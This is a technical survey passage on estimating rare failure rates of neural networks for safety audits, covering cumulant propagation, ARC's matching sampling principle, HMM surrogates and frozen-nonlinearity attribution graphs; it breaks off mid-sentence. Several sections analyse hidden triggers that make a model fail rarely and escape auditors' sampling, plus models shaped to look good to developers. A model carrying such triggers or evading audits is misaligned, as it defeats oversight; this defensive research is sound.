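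Means and covariances are not always enough. Suppose the output is instead 1 whenever $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 3. The sum has mean 0.798 and variance 0.363, and a Gaussian with those values exceeds 3 with probability 0.00013. The true probability is 0.0027, about 20 times higher, because the sum is $|x|$, whose distribution has a long upper tail. Its third cumulant is 0.218, while a Gaussian's is 0. A standard correction that uses this number raises the estimate to about 0.0012. Errors in the shape of a distribution matter most in the tails, where rare failures are.

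Replacing the true distribution of $|x|$ with a Gaussian is an example of deduction-projection estimation. A deduction-projection estimator works through the network layer by layer, replacing the distribution at each layer with the best fit from a manageable family, such as Gaussians or the richer family of distributions described by their first few cumulants.

The length of the list limits how rich the family can be. For a layer of 256 units, the table of third-order cumulants has about 16.8 million entries and the fourth-order table has about 4.3 billion, though many entries repeat. The user therefore chooses a maximum order $K$ and ignores most cumulants of higher order.

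### The result for wide random networks

In May 2026, ARC published a version of the method that outperforms sampling on one class of networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) covers multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are feedforward networks with every unit connected to every unit in the next layer. All layers have the same width $n$. The inputs are independent standard Gaussians, and the weights are drawn independently from a Gaussian with variance $2/n$. The algorithm takes the weights of one particular network and estimates that network's average output.

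Each random run of such a network takes about $n^2$ multiplications per layer, and a typical error of $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs. Sampling therefore costs

$$O\!\left(\frac{n^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right), \qquad \text{compared with} \qquad O\!\left(\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

for the best version of cumulant propagation. The saving comes from storing the high-order cumulants in a compressed form, which makes the algorithm faster by a factor of about $n$ without changing its answer.

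The theorem applies only when the number of layers stays fixed as the width grows and the activation functions are polynomials. The second condition excludes ReLU, although Wu and colleagues expect that the proof can be extended. The squared error must be of order $1/n^2$ or smaller, but it can't shrink faster than every power of $1/n$. The guarantee is an average over random choices of weights, so the error on one particular network could still be large.

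The approximation works because randomness keeps the covariance between two different units small, typically about $1/\sqrt n$ at width $n$. At width 256, the covariance is about 1/16 and its square is about 1/256, so the higher-order terms of a series in powers of the covariance soon become negligible. A unit's variance doesn't shrink with width, so the algorithm handles repeated units separately. When Wu and colleagues removed this adjustment and a related one, the error stopped falling as the width increased.

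They tested the method on ReLU networks, using the averages over $2^{34}$ (about 17 billion) random runs as the ground truth. At width 256 with four hidden layers, their best algorithms did better than sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. With two hidden layers, the advantage was about a thousandfold. With eight, the method did worse than sampling when it tracked fourth-order cumulants. It is an open problem whether the method can match sampling in very deep networks.

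The rare-event tests replaced the last ReLU with a threshold that returned 1 for values above 3. Cumulant propagation used about as much arithmetic as running the network on 5,695 random inputs. For probabilities below about 1 in 5,695, sampling with that budget is worse than guessing zero. Cumulant propagation had a relative error of under 30 per cent at probabilities a hundred times lower, or roughly two in a million. It outperformed every other method in the comparison until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than 1 in 5,695.

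These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The method often takes longer to run than sampling, which the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) attributes to a lack of effort to optimise the code.

A much bigger limitation is that the weights are random, so the networks have learned nothing. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and an algorithm that keeps only the low orders would miss them. Wu and colleagues did train a small network to match a random one by minimising an estimate of the error. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest the estimates may have become less reliable as the weights moved away from their random starting values.

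ARC has since launched a public contest to improve the estimates, again for random networks, with a prize pool of at least $100,000. The co-organiser, AIcrowd, calls methods for trained networks the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard".

### Repairing a false independence assumption

To show how independence can help, ARC gives the example of a failure that requires three conditions at once, each of which holds on one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the failure probability is $(10^{-6})^3 = 10^{-18}$. Estimating this probability by counting failures would take about $10^{18}$ runs, but ARC calculates that about three million are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately and multiply them.

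Now suppose that one input in ten million contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase, that makes all three conditions true. Each condition still holds on one input in a million overall, so the three separate probabilities are the same as before. On inputs without the trigger, each condition has a probability of about $9 \times 10^{-7}$. If the conditions are independent on those inputs, then

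$$P(\text{failure}) = 10^{-7} \cdot 1 + (1 - 10^{-7}) \cdot (9 \times 10^{-7})^3 \approx 10^{-7}.$$

The simple product was too low by a factor of 100 billion. Fixing the trigger at each of its two values corrects the estimate, because the product rule is valid within each case. This is cutset conditioning with a single binary variable.

An estimate that tracked covariances would still have been more than 300,000 times too low. Each pair of conditions has a covariance of about $10^{-7}$, and a calculation that uses the means and covariances but sets the third-order cumulant to zero gives $3 \times 10^{-13}$. If the failure required ten conditions with the same trigger, an estimator that did not condition on the trigger would need cumulants up to the tenth order, while one that did would still need only two cases.

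But the auditor has to know about the trigger. A sample of three million random inputs has only about a one in four chance of including it, and an auditor who draws it once may not recognise it. Cutset sampling would have the same problem, since its random draws would nearly always leave the trigger absent. If the trigger is an internal state instead of a phrase, the auditor also needs to know its probability and how the other activations behave when it occurs. An auditor who can't rule out an unknown trigger of probability $10^{-7}$ can't justify claiming a failure rate below $10^{-7}$, however small the product is.

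### The matching sampling principle

ARC conjectures that a mechanistic estimate can always do at least as well as sampling if it comes with a good enough description of the network's structure. It calls this the matching sampling principle. For a network $M$ and any tolerance $\varepsilon$, there should be an estimate $G$ that takes no longer than about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network and satisfies

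$$\big(G - E[M(x)]\big)^2 \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathrm{Var}[M(x)].$$

The right-hand side is the expected squared error of an average over $1/\varepsilon^2$ random runs. The description may be about as long as the network's list of weights, and it doesn't have to make sense to a person.

As stated, the principle has a loophole, because the description could contain the answer. ARC closes it by requiring one description to work for many randomly chosen questions about the same network. "Mechanistic" does not yet have a formal definition, so the principle guides ARC's research but is not a precise mathematical conjecture.

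One of ARC's examples is a circuit with 100 input bits that returns 1 on 49 per cent of inputs, when a simple argument suggests 50 per cent. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. But if only the first ten bits affect the output, an estimator given this information can get the exact average by running the circuit once for each of the 1,024 combinations of those bits. The ten bits are again a cutset, and fixing them makes the output constant.

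The example also shows why ARC promises only to match sampling. Suppose there is time for just 512 runs. The estimator can check half of the combinations and presume that half of the others return 1. If the outputs look like coin tosses, its typical error is about 1.1 percentage points, a modest improvement on the 2.2 points typical of 512 random runs. ARC expects much larger gains on trained networks, because they should have more structure to exploit.

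ARC has so far solved only special cases, such as estimating the probability that a random vector $x$ satisfies $v_1 \cdot x \ge 0, \dots, v_k \cdot x \ge 0$, where the vectors $v_i$ are also random. This is the probability that $k$ ReLU units in one layer are all on, if the units have no bias terms. Verifiers could use such probabilities to add up failure rates over activation patterns instead of boxes of inputs. ARC's algorithm multiplies in one condition at a time, each time replacing the result with the closest low-degree polynomial, whose average is easy to compute. ARC does not yet have a method for trained weight vectors.

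### Tests on trained transformers

The main tests on trained language models use a simpler approach. Wu and Hilton studied transformers with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and computer code. For each of eight input distributions, such as random hexadecimal strings or shuffled Python tokens, they chose 256 tokens that the model rarely predicts. They measured the true probabilities with $2^{32}$ runs, about 65,000 times as many as they allowed the methods they were testing.

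Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws more of the inputs that are likely to produce the target token and then corrects for this. Suppose a token appears exactly when the input contains a certain phrase, which has probability $10^{-6}$. If the method inserts the phrase into half of its samples, it counts each success as $10^{-6}/0.5 = 2 \times 10^{-6}$, and the average over all samples is $10^{-6}$.

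Another method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), relies on the presumption of independence. It records activation vectors from just before the model computes its scores for each token, and splits each vector into a part $a$, along a direction that favours the target token, and a remainder $b$. The two parts are uncorrelated, and the method treats them as fully independent. It can then combine every $a$ with every $b$, so 65,536 recorded vectors would give 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would make the model predict the target.

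Importance sampling was the most accurate, followed by QLD. A simple Gaussian fit was barely better than guessing the same constant for every token. Wu and Hilton still think methods like QLD could be useful because importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure. For a model that computes a cryptographic hash, nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, yet the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

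The ranking depends partly on how one scores the estimates. Importance sampling often returned zero, for which Wu and Hilton's error measure is undefined, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted curve. Fitting it required the true probabilities, which an auditor wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu therefore repeated the comparison in July 2026 with an error measure that accepts zeros, and found that QLD overestimates the probabilities of the rarest events most. Activations have heavy tails, and removing the correlation between two parts doesn't make them independent.

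Parulekar and Liu replace the independence step with a chain of conditional probabilities. They define a score $s$ for how close an activation vector is to producing the target token, and raise a threshold in stages $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K$:

$$P(s \ge L_K) = P(s \ge L_1) \prod_{k=2}^{K} P(s \ge L_k \mid s \ge L_{k-1}).$$

Twenty stages with a probability of one half each would give about one in a million, and each stage is easy to sample. This identity doesn't assume independence, but the method needs a distribution to draw activations from. By default, it fits one that treats the coordinates as independent after removing their correlations, so part of the original independence assumption remains. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the new method was better than QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and about equal on the two-layer model. When underestimates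 were penalized much more heavily, QLD was better because it tends to overestimate, which an auditor looking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer.

Both QLD and the staged method learn their distributions from sampled activations. If a trigger of probability $10^{-7}$ puts the model into a state unlike any other, 65,536 samples have less than a 1 per cent chance of including that trigger. The tests also covered only single predicted tokens and inputs with independent tokens, whereas dangerous behaviour would probably span long outputs.

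Estimates based on the weights have had little success with trained networks, although one came closer than the compact proofs to a small transformer's actual accuracy. ARC has released a set of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters as test cases. According to a summary by 4o4-ai, the largest one that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. In the discussion below Paul Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC concedes that it can't yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard.

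### Finding structure, hidden structure and real inputs

The most serious objection is that someone has to find which dependencies in a trained network matter, and there may be millions to search through. ARC proposes building the description of this structure during training. At each training step, an algorithm would update "advice" about which high-order cumulants to track. In one version, the trained weights would be described as a typical draw from a more structured distribution, so that methods for random networks would apply again. ARC would accept a search that uses as much compute as training.

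No working algorithm of this kind exists. ARC says it doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of the problem, and that continued failure on simple cases would be a major warning sign. Christiano puts the chance that finding explanations is tractable below 50 per cent. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.

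A network's structure might also be impossible to recover from its weights. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of the code reveals anything beyond its inputs and outputs. ARC accepts that its methods would fail on a network scrambled this way, which is another reason it wants to monitor training, when the structure first appears. That could work for a developer, but an outside auditor who receives only the finished weights would also need the training record and would have to trust that it was genuine.

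Real prompts don't come from a known formula, so their distribution has to be learned from samples. ARC argues that this is safe as long as the analysis of the model itself remains mechanistic, because training may have shaped the model to look good to its developers, but nothing has shaped the world's data in that way. Learning the distribution first can also give a more accurate estimate from the same samples. Suppose that inputs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean, which is in fact 0, and that the model fails whenever the input exceeds 3. The failure rate is 0.00135, and counting failures among 1,000 samples gives a typical error of 86 per cent of that rate. Using the same samples to estimate the mean, and then computing the failure rate from the curve, reduces the error to about 10 per cent.

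The improvement depends on the bell curve being accurate far out in the tail, where few samples are available to check it. ARC says it has spent very little time on this problem. ARC's distinction between the model and the world is also weaker for a public chatbot than for a scientific instrument, because some users write prompts to make the model fail. An auditor would have to predict how often they will try and what they will discover, and past prompts may be a poor guide to either.

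## Replacing the network with a model that permits exact inference

An auditor can fit a simpler surrogate model to imitate a network and analyse the surrogate instead. With the right kind of surrogate, the auditor can compute every probability in it exactly with little computation, including probabilities with some variables fixed. Any error then comes from how closely the surrogate matches the network, which is very hard to check for rare failures.

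### Probabilistic circuits

Many of these surrogates are probabilistic circuits, which compute a probability through weighted sums and products of simple distributions. Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2023), in *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation*, describe them as a common framework for several older models, including graphical models of limited treewidth. The two sensors from the alarm example make a small circuit:

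$$P(b, c) = \tfrac12 P(b \mid \text{storm})\,P(c \mid \text{storm}) + \tfrac12 P(b \mid \text{calm})\,P(c \mid \text{calm}).$$

To find the probability that the first sensor tripped, whatever the second one did, we replace both factors for the second sensor with 1. This gives ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.5. The probability that both tripped is 0.34, and dividing it by 0.5 gives the same 0.68 as before. Each query takes one pass through the circuit. With 100 sensors, replacing the factors for 99 of them with 1 gives the same result as summing over $2^{99}$ combinations.

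The shortcut depends on two structural rules. Decomposability requires that parts multiplied together share no variables. The product of a binary variable $x$ and $1 - x$ breaks this rule. It is always zero, so its sum over both values of $x$ is 0, but summing each factor separately and then multiplying gives 1. Smoothness requires that parts added together cover the same variables. If one term involves $x$ and $y$ and another only $x$, summing over both values of $y$ should count the second term twice, but a single pass counts it once.

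A circuit that obeys both rules can still be enormous. The rules guarantee only that the work grows in proportion to the circuit's size.

### Cutset networks

A cutset network is a probabilistic circuit with cutset conditioning built in. *Cutset Bayesian Networks* (Rahman, Jin and Gogate) defines it as a tree in which each branching point fixes one variable and assigns a probability to each of its values. Other points split the remaining variables into independent groups, and every branch ends in a Bayesian network without loops. As with context-specific cutsets, different branches can fix different variables.

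A program learns the tree from data. It picks the variable that shares the most information with the others, divides the examples by that variable's value, and repeats this on each part. When a part has few examples left, the program fits the best loop-free network it can. The result is always easy to analyse, but it may fit the data badly.

Cutset Bayesian networks are a compromise. They divide the variables into two groups, $X$ and $Y$, and write

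$$P(x, y) = P_B(x)\, P_C(y \mid x).$$

The first factor is an ordinary, densely connected Bayesian network. The second is a cutset network in which small classifiers compute all the probabilities from $x$. Once $x$ is fixed, inference over $y$ is exact and fast. If part of $x$ is unknown, the user samples it, as in cutset sampling.

Rahman and colleagues tested this on 20 datasets with 16 to 1,556 binary variables, assigning variables to $X$ at random. The table shows scores averaged over the datasets, and scores closer to zero are better. The first score is the log-probability of a new example under the model. The other two are the log-probabilities, per variable, of the true values of hidden variables given the other variables.

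| Share of variables in $X$ | New examples | Half the variables hidden | 80% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (cutset networks) | −54.14 | −0.258 | −0.223 |
| 20% | −52.93 | −0.221 | −0.218 |
| 50% | −51.68 | −0.217 | −0.209 |
| 80% | −51.38 | −0.218 | −0.210 |
| All (Bayesian network) | −51.42 | −0.222 | −0.206 |

The fully tractable model was the only one that answered exactly, without sampling, but it did worst in every column because the model itself was worse.

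Choosing, for each dataset, the mixed version whose samples varied least improved the last two scores to −0.204 and −0.199. Rahman and colleagues say that this choice almost always beats both alternatives. Their figures support that for cutset networks, but it beat the ordinary Bayesian network on 13 of the 20 datasets when half the variables were hidden, and on only nine (with three ties) when 80 per cent were hidden.

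Dong, Roy and colleagues (2022) extend the idea to continuous variables in *Conditionally Tractable Density Estimation using Neural Networks*. They keep a complex distribution over a few variables and let a neural network set the parameters of a tractable distribution over the others. They report that the model's predictions on real datasets are comparable to or better than those of competing models. But inference is exact only if the user observes every variable in the complex part. Otherwise, it again requires sampling.

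### A cutset network that explains video labels

In *Deciphering a Deep Learning Black-Box via a Cutset Network*, Roy, Nourani and colleagues put a conditional cutset network on top of GoogLeNet, a 22-layer image network. GoogLeNet labels each frame of a cooking video with an action, an object and a location, chosen from 28 labels. The cutset network treats these labels as noisy sensor readings and computes the probabilities of the true labels. A dynamic version also uses the previous frame.

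On 9,355 test frames, GoogLeNet got all three labels right 79.2 per cent of the time. The cutset network raised this to 79.6 per cent and the dynamic version to 81.7 per cent. However, the overlap between predicted and true labels was slightly lower for the simple cutset network than for GoogLeNet alone (0.856 against 0.861).

The system answers questions such as "Did the person cut a carrot?" and shows the relevant clips with its most probable alternatives. In a study with 80 online workers, those who saw these explanations made fewer mistakes and worked faster than those who saw only the answers. The researchers arranged for 80 per cent of the system's answers to be correct, so that participants would have errors to catch.

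The cutset network models how GoogLeNet's predicted labels relate to the true labels on videos like those in the training set, but not how GoogLeNet computes its predictions. For example, it can learn that GoogLeNet often confuses carrots with oranges, and a user might guess that their colour is responsible, but the cutset network contains no information about how GoogLeNet processes colour.

### Hidden Markov models fitted to language models

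For language models, the usual tractable surrogate is a hidden Markov model (HMM). At each position, an HMM draws a hidden state given only the previous state, then draws a token given only the new state. The hidden state is a separating set because fixing it makes the earlier and later text independent. An HMM with 4,096 states has 4,096 cases to add up at each position, whereas a layer of 4,096 on/off units has $2^{4096}$.

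For their method, GeLaTo, Zhang, Dang and colleagues fitted an HMM with 4,096 states to 32-token texts sampled from a version of GPT2-large, using 200,000 fresh samples in each of 40 rounds. Training maximises the probability that the HMM gives to the samples. This is equivalent to minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log\big(P(x)/Q(x)\big)$ over texts from the language model, where $P$ is the language model's distribution and $Q$ the HMM's. *Norm-Q* (2025), a paper on compressing such models, reports that an HMM of this size has 223 million parameters, compared with 774 million in GPT2-large.

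A small example shows how to condition an HMM on future text. Suppose that it has a neutral state, which never produces a banned word, and an angry state, which produces one 10 per cent of the time. The neutral state leads to the angry one with probability 0.01, and the angry state continues with probability 0.9. Let $s_k(z)$ be the probability that the next $k$ tokens contain no banned word, starting from state $z$. Then $s_0 = 1$ and

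$$s_k(z) = \sum_{z'} P(z' \mid z)\, P(\text{allowed} \mid z')\, s_{k-1}(z').$$

For one token, this gives 0.999 from the neutral state and 0.91 from the angry one. For two tokens from the neutral state, it gives 0.99 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.91 ≈ 0.9972. A text of 100 tokens takes 100 such steps, with no need to list the possible texts.

GeLaTo uses this kind of calculation to make a language model include given keywords. Ctrl-G, which Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, describe, accepts any constraint $\alpha$ that a finite automaton can check. A finite automaton reads the text one token at a time and remembers only which of a few states it is in. To check for the phrase "gets cold", it needs three: no progress, "gets" just read, and phrase found. Ctrl-G runs the recursion over pairs of an HMM state and an automaton state, then chooses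 each token according to

$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, \alpha) \;\propto\; P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\; Q(\alpha \mid x_{\le t}).$$

For $n$ tokens, $m$ transitions in the automaton and $h$ hidden states, the work is of order $nmh^2$.

In the largest test, Ctrl-G paired a language model of 7 billion parameters with an HMM of 32,768 states, or about 2 billion parameters, fitted to 5 million samples. It had to continue stories or fill gaps in them, using required phrases and keeping to length limits. Every Ctrl-G output met its constraints. Ctrl-G's outputs both met the constraints and scored above 3 out of 5 with human raters in 92 per cent of continuations and 79 per cent of insertions, compared with 56 and 24 per cent for GPT-4.

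Ctrl-G always satisfies the constraint because it gives probability zero to any token that would make the constraint impossible to satisfy. This guarantee comes from the automaton, so the perfect record is not evidence that the HMM resembles the language model. If every nonzero HMM probability were set to 1, the outputs would still obey the constraint, but they would often read badly because nothing would steer the earlier text toward the required phrase.

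Toxicity has no such automaton, so in *TRACE Back from the Future*, Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025) give each token a weight between 0 and 1 and multiply the weights to estimate the probability that a text is harmless. The product fits into the recursion, but it ignores word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get the same score. With GPT2-large, the method still reduced the estimated chance of at least one toxic text in 25 continuations of a prompt from 25.4 to 2.6 per cent, and generation took only about 10 per cent longer. Weng and colleagues state that the probability is exact only for the HMM.

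A better fit helps. In the GeLaTo experiments, text quality rose as the HMM came closer to the language model. With Gemma-2B, training the HMM for TRACE on 10 million samples instead of 1 million reduced the estimated chance of at least one toxic text in 25 continuations from 3 to 2 per cent. The fit also depends on the kind of text. *Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026) uses an HMM to guide a model during training on mathematics. Because mathematical reasoning differs so much from ordinary text, the HMM is deliberately overfitted to answers to the training problems, which improved control. An auditor who did the same would have a surrogate that is of little use beyond those problems.

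HMMs also have a memory limit that more training can't remove. In an HMM with 32,768 states, the current state carries at most 15 bits of information about the earlier text. Suppose a prompt contains a random five-digit number and the language model always repeats it correctly at the end. There are 100,000 possible numbers, so the HMM can be right at most 32.8 per cent of the time.

### Compiling a small binary network exactly

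If all the inputs and units of a network are binary, an auditor may be able to build an exact replacement instead of fitting an approximate one. One such replacement is a decision diagram, which reads the input bits in a fixed order and merges partial readings whose differences can no longer affect the output. For a unit that turns on when at least half of its 100 input bits are 1, only the number of 1s read so far matters. There is one possible count before the first bit, two before the second, and so on, so the diagram needs at most 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 nodes to represent all $2^{100}$ inputs. One pass backward through the diagram counts the inputs that turn the unit on. If the bits are independent with known probabilities, a similar pass gives the exact probability that the unit turns on.

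Combining units is much harder. If ten units read the same 100 bits, each with its own pattern of 1 and −1 weights, the diagram may have to track ten running totals at once. Each total can take up to 101 values, so there can be as many as $101^{10}$ (about $10^{20}$) combinations. Many of these may merge or never occur, but the auditor usually has to try building the diagram to find out.

The reading order also affects the diagram's size. A diagram that checks whether two 50-bit strings are equal needs only a few nodes per pair of bits if it reads corresponding bits together. If it reads the whole first string before the second, it needs a separate node for each possible first string, or $2^{50}$ nodes.

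No choice of order solves the problem in general. A small binary network can evaluate any logical formula, and a decision diagram makes it easy to count the formula's satisfying assignments. A method that quickly produced a small diagram for every network would therefore solve this counting problem quickly, and the problem is #P-complete. If a network has real-valued activations, the auditor would have to round them first, and the diagram would be exact only for the rounded network.

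### From the surrogate back to the network

A fitted surrogate is useful for an audit only if its probabilities also hold for the network. The standard measure of the gap is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event:

$$\delta = \max_E |P(E) - Q(E)|.$$

Suppose that $\delta = 0.01$ and an exact calculation shows that the surrogate never fails. The network could still match the surrogate on 99 per cent of runs and fail on the other 1 per cent. If the surrogate's failure rate were 0.001, the network's would be at most 0.011. A surrogate this close can therefore rule out common failures, but it can't establish that any failure is rarer than 1 in 100.

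Conditioning can make the error larger. The surrogate's probabilities given a condition $C$ can differ from the true ones by up to $\delta / P(C)$. If $C$ holds on 2 per cent of runs and $\delta = 0.01$, the surrogate might give a conditional failure probability of 0.5 when the true value is 1. An auditor who fixes several variables to isolate an unusual case will soon reach conditions this rare.

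These are worst cases, and the error for a particular failure may be far smaller than $\delta$, but this is hard to show. Pinsker's inequality gives $\delta \le \sqrt{D/2}$, where $D$ is the KL divergence in natural-log units, so guaranteeing an error of at most one in a million this way would require $D$ to be below $2 \times 10^{-12}$. Training also gives little protection. If a failure has probability $10^{-6}$ in the language model and $10^{-9}$ in the HMM, this thousandfold underestimate may add as little as about 0.000006 to $D$. A failure as rare as the earlier one-in-ten-million trigger would probably not appear among 5 million training samples.

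A safer use of the surrogate is to find candidate failures and let the real network check them. This is importance sampling, with texts drawn from $Q(x \mid E)$, the surrogate's distribution over failures:

$$P(E) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q(\cdot \mid E)}\left[\frac{P(x)\,Q(E)}{Q(x)}\right].$$

The estimate is correct on average even if the HMM is a poor surrogate, as long as every failure the network can produce is also possible under the HMM. But if the HMM gives some type of failure far too low a probability, the samples will nearly always miss it and the estimate will usually be too low.

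The correction applies only to the failure rate. The hidden states of an HMM fitted to a language model's outputs needn't correspond to any unit or feature in the network, so the HMM can't show which internal route produced a failure.

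## Freezing attention, normalisation and gates on one input

The auditor freezes the quantities that make the network nonlinear at their values on one prompt. The rest of the network is then a linear map, which the auditor can analyse with ordinary matrix algebra. This map describes the network almost exactly on that prompt but can be badly wrong on another, whereas a surrogate model approximates the network over a whole distribution of inputs.

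### Three nonlinear operations

Most of the arithmetic in a transformer is linear, because it consists of multiplying vectors by weight matrices and adding the results to the residual stream. The nonlinearity comes from normalisation, activation functions and attention. Each of these multiplies something linear in the input by a factor that depends nonlinearly on the input. Freezing that factor leaves only the linear part. In the formulas below, an asterisk marks a value recorded on the chosen input.

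Normalisation rescales a vector so that its entries have a standard size. A common version divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, $r(x)$, and the frozen version keeps the recorded denominator:

$$\frac{x}{r(x)} \quad\longrightarrow\quad \frac{x}{r(x^*)}.$$

The vector (1, 7) has a root mean square of 5, so normalisation divides it by 5 to give (0.2, 1.4). Doubling the vector also doubles the denominator, so the result stays the same. With the denominator frozen at 5, the doubled vector gives (0.4, 2.8).

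Many recent language models use activation functions with a smooth gate instead of a ReLU. The Swish function multiplies its input $z$ by $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which lies between 0 and 1, and freezing this gate gives

$$z\,\sigma(z) \quad\longrightarrow\quad z\,\sigma(z^*).$$

At $z^* = 2$ the gate is 0.88. The frozen function is exact there, but at $z = -2$ it gives −1.76 when the true value is −0.24. A ReLU's gate is always exactly 0 or 1, so its frozen version stays correct until $z$ changes sign.

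An attention head's score $s_j$ for position $j$ is the product of a query vector from the current position and a key vector from position $j$. The softmax function turns these scores into the head's weights,

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}},$$

and the head outputs $\sum_j a_j V x_j$, where $V$ is a weight matrix and $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$. Freezing the weights gives $\sum_j a_j^* V x_j$, which is linear in the vectors.

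Some newer models, such as Qwen3.5, alternate ordinary attention with layers that keep a running summary of the text (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*). Freezing the queries, keys and retention factors in those layers would also leave a linear map.

Freezing attention, normalisation and gates means fixing far more than a few variables. In a small transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads, a prompt of 100 tokens produces about 727,000 attention weights. An auditor can't go through every combination of their values, as cutset conditioning would require, so they examine only the one that occurred.

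### A linear map for a whole language model

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, applied all three kinds of freezing to complete language models. For each token in the prompt, the method computes a matrix $J_i$ that multiplies the token's input vector $x_i$. Together the matrices reproduce the vector $y$ from which the model predicts the next token:

$$y^* = \sum_i J_i(x^*)\, x_i^*.$$

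Multiplying the ordinary matrix of derivatives, called the Jacobian, by the input does not generally give the output. For example, the derivative of $x^2$ at $x = 3$ is 6, and 6 × 3 is 18, not 9. If we instead write the function as $x \cdot x$ and hold one factor at 3, the derivative is 3, and 3 × 3 is 9. Golden does the same with software that treats the frozen quantities as constants when it calculates derivatives, and calls the result a detached Jacobian. The model's weights and output don't change. The reconstruction also relies on the linear layers having no added constants, which is the case in many models with public weights.

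Golden tested models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi 4, Mistral and OLMo 2 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. The reconstruction error was small enough to attribute to rounding, with a standard deviation of about a millionth of the output's in 32-bit arithmetic and about a thousandth in 16-bit arithmetic.

The matrices have very low effective rank. In Llama 3.2 3B, each one is 3,072 by 3,072, but a few directions account for most of its effect. Golden measures this with the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. For example, singular values of 10, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of 1.02. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the strongest output directions correspond to candidate next words such as "most" and "one", and some of the strongest input directions correspond to "bridge" and "Marin". The stable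 rank of the map from the input to a given layer is lower for deeper layers.

Reproducing one output is a weak test, because a linear map can always do it. For any nonzero input $x^*$ and any output $y^*$, the matrix

$$\frac{y^* x^{*\mathsf T}}{\lVert x^* \rVert^2}$$

turns one into the other exactly, and its rank is 1. Golden's matrices are more informative because they come from the network's own weights, but neither their accuracy nor their low rank shows that the network uses a few directions on other prompts. There is also some choice in what to freeze. If a unit multiplies 2 by 3, freezing the first factor credits the whole result to the second, and freezing the second credits it to the first.

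Golden states that the matrices change greatly even a short distance from the original input vectors, and that each new sequence needs its own. In one experiment, Golden deliberately used a matrix on the wrong input, taking the matrix for "The Golden Gate" from a middle layer and mixing its output into the model's processing of other prompts. A model completing a sentence about a trip to Arizona then placed a "Bright Golden Gate Bridge" trail in the Grand Canyon. So the matrix had captured something about the bridge, but it poorly described how the model handles Arizona.

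### What frozen attention weights hide

Suppose that an attention head reads two tokens with values 1 and 3, and gives them weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Its output is

$$0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 3 = 1.5.$$

The second token now changes. Its value becomes 5, and its new key raises its weight to 0.5, which leaves 0.5 for the first token. The true output is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 5 = 3$, while the frozen map predicts $0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 5 = 2$.

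In general, the change in a head's output has two parts:

$$\sum_j a_j v_j - \sum_j a_j^* v_j^* = \sum_j a_j^*\,(v_j - v_j^*) + \sum_j (a_j - a_j^*)\,v_j.$$

The frozen map includes only the first part, which is 0.5 in the example. The second part, which is 1, comes from the head redistributing its attention and makes up two-thirds of the change. A modest change in score is enough to cause this, since the first token's lead only has to fall from $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$ under the original weights to zero under the new ones.

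### Building an attribution graph

Golden's matrices connect the input to the output, or to a chosen layer, but they don't divide the computation into steps that a person could name. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, do this with attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features influence one another on one prompt. They work at the AI company Anthropic, and applied the method to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. It has six steps:

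1. **Replace the feedforward layers with sparse features.** A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a feedforward layer's output from the layer's input instead of rebuilding a vector from itself. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feedforward outputs of that layer and all later ones.
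2. **Add error terms.** On the chosen prompt, the program subtracts the transcoder's prediction from the true output of each feedforward layer and adds the difference back as a constant. The modified model then gives exactly the same output as the original.
3. **Freeze attention weights and normalisation denominators.** The only nonlinearity left is the threshold that decides whether each feature is active.
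4. **Compute the linear effects.** If feature $s$ has activation $a_s$ and the frozen paths from $s$ to feature $t$ have a combined weight $w_{s \to t}$, the edge between them is $a_s w_{s \to t}$. The edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold. For example, contributions of 1.0 and −0.6 from two earlier features and 0.1 from an error term would give 0.5.
5. **Prune.** Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. The program estimates each node's influence on the output through every path, direct or indirect, and removes the weakest nodes and edges.
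6. **Test by intervention.** The researchers group similar features, suppress or invert a group in the original model, and check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts.

To calculate the influences in step 5, the program makes all the edges positive and scales them so that the edges into each node add up to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, the total over paths of every length is

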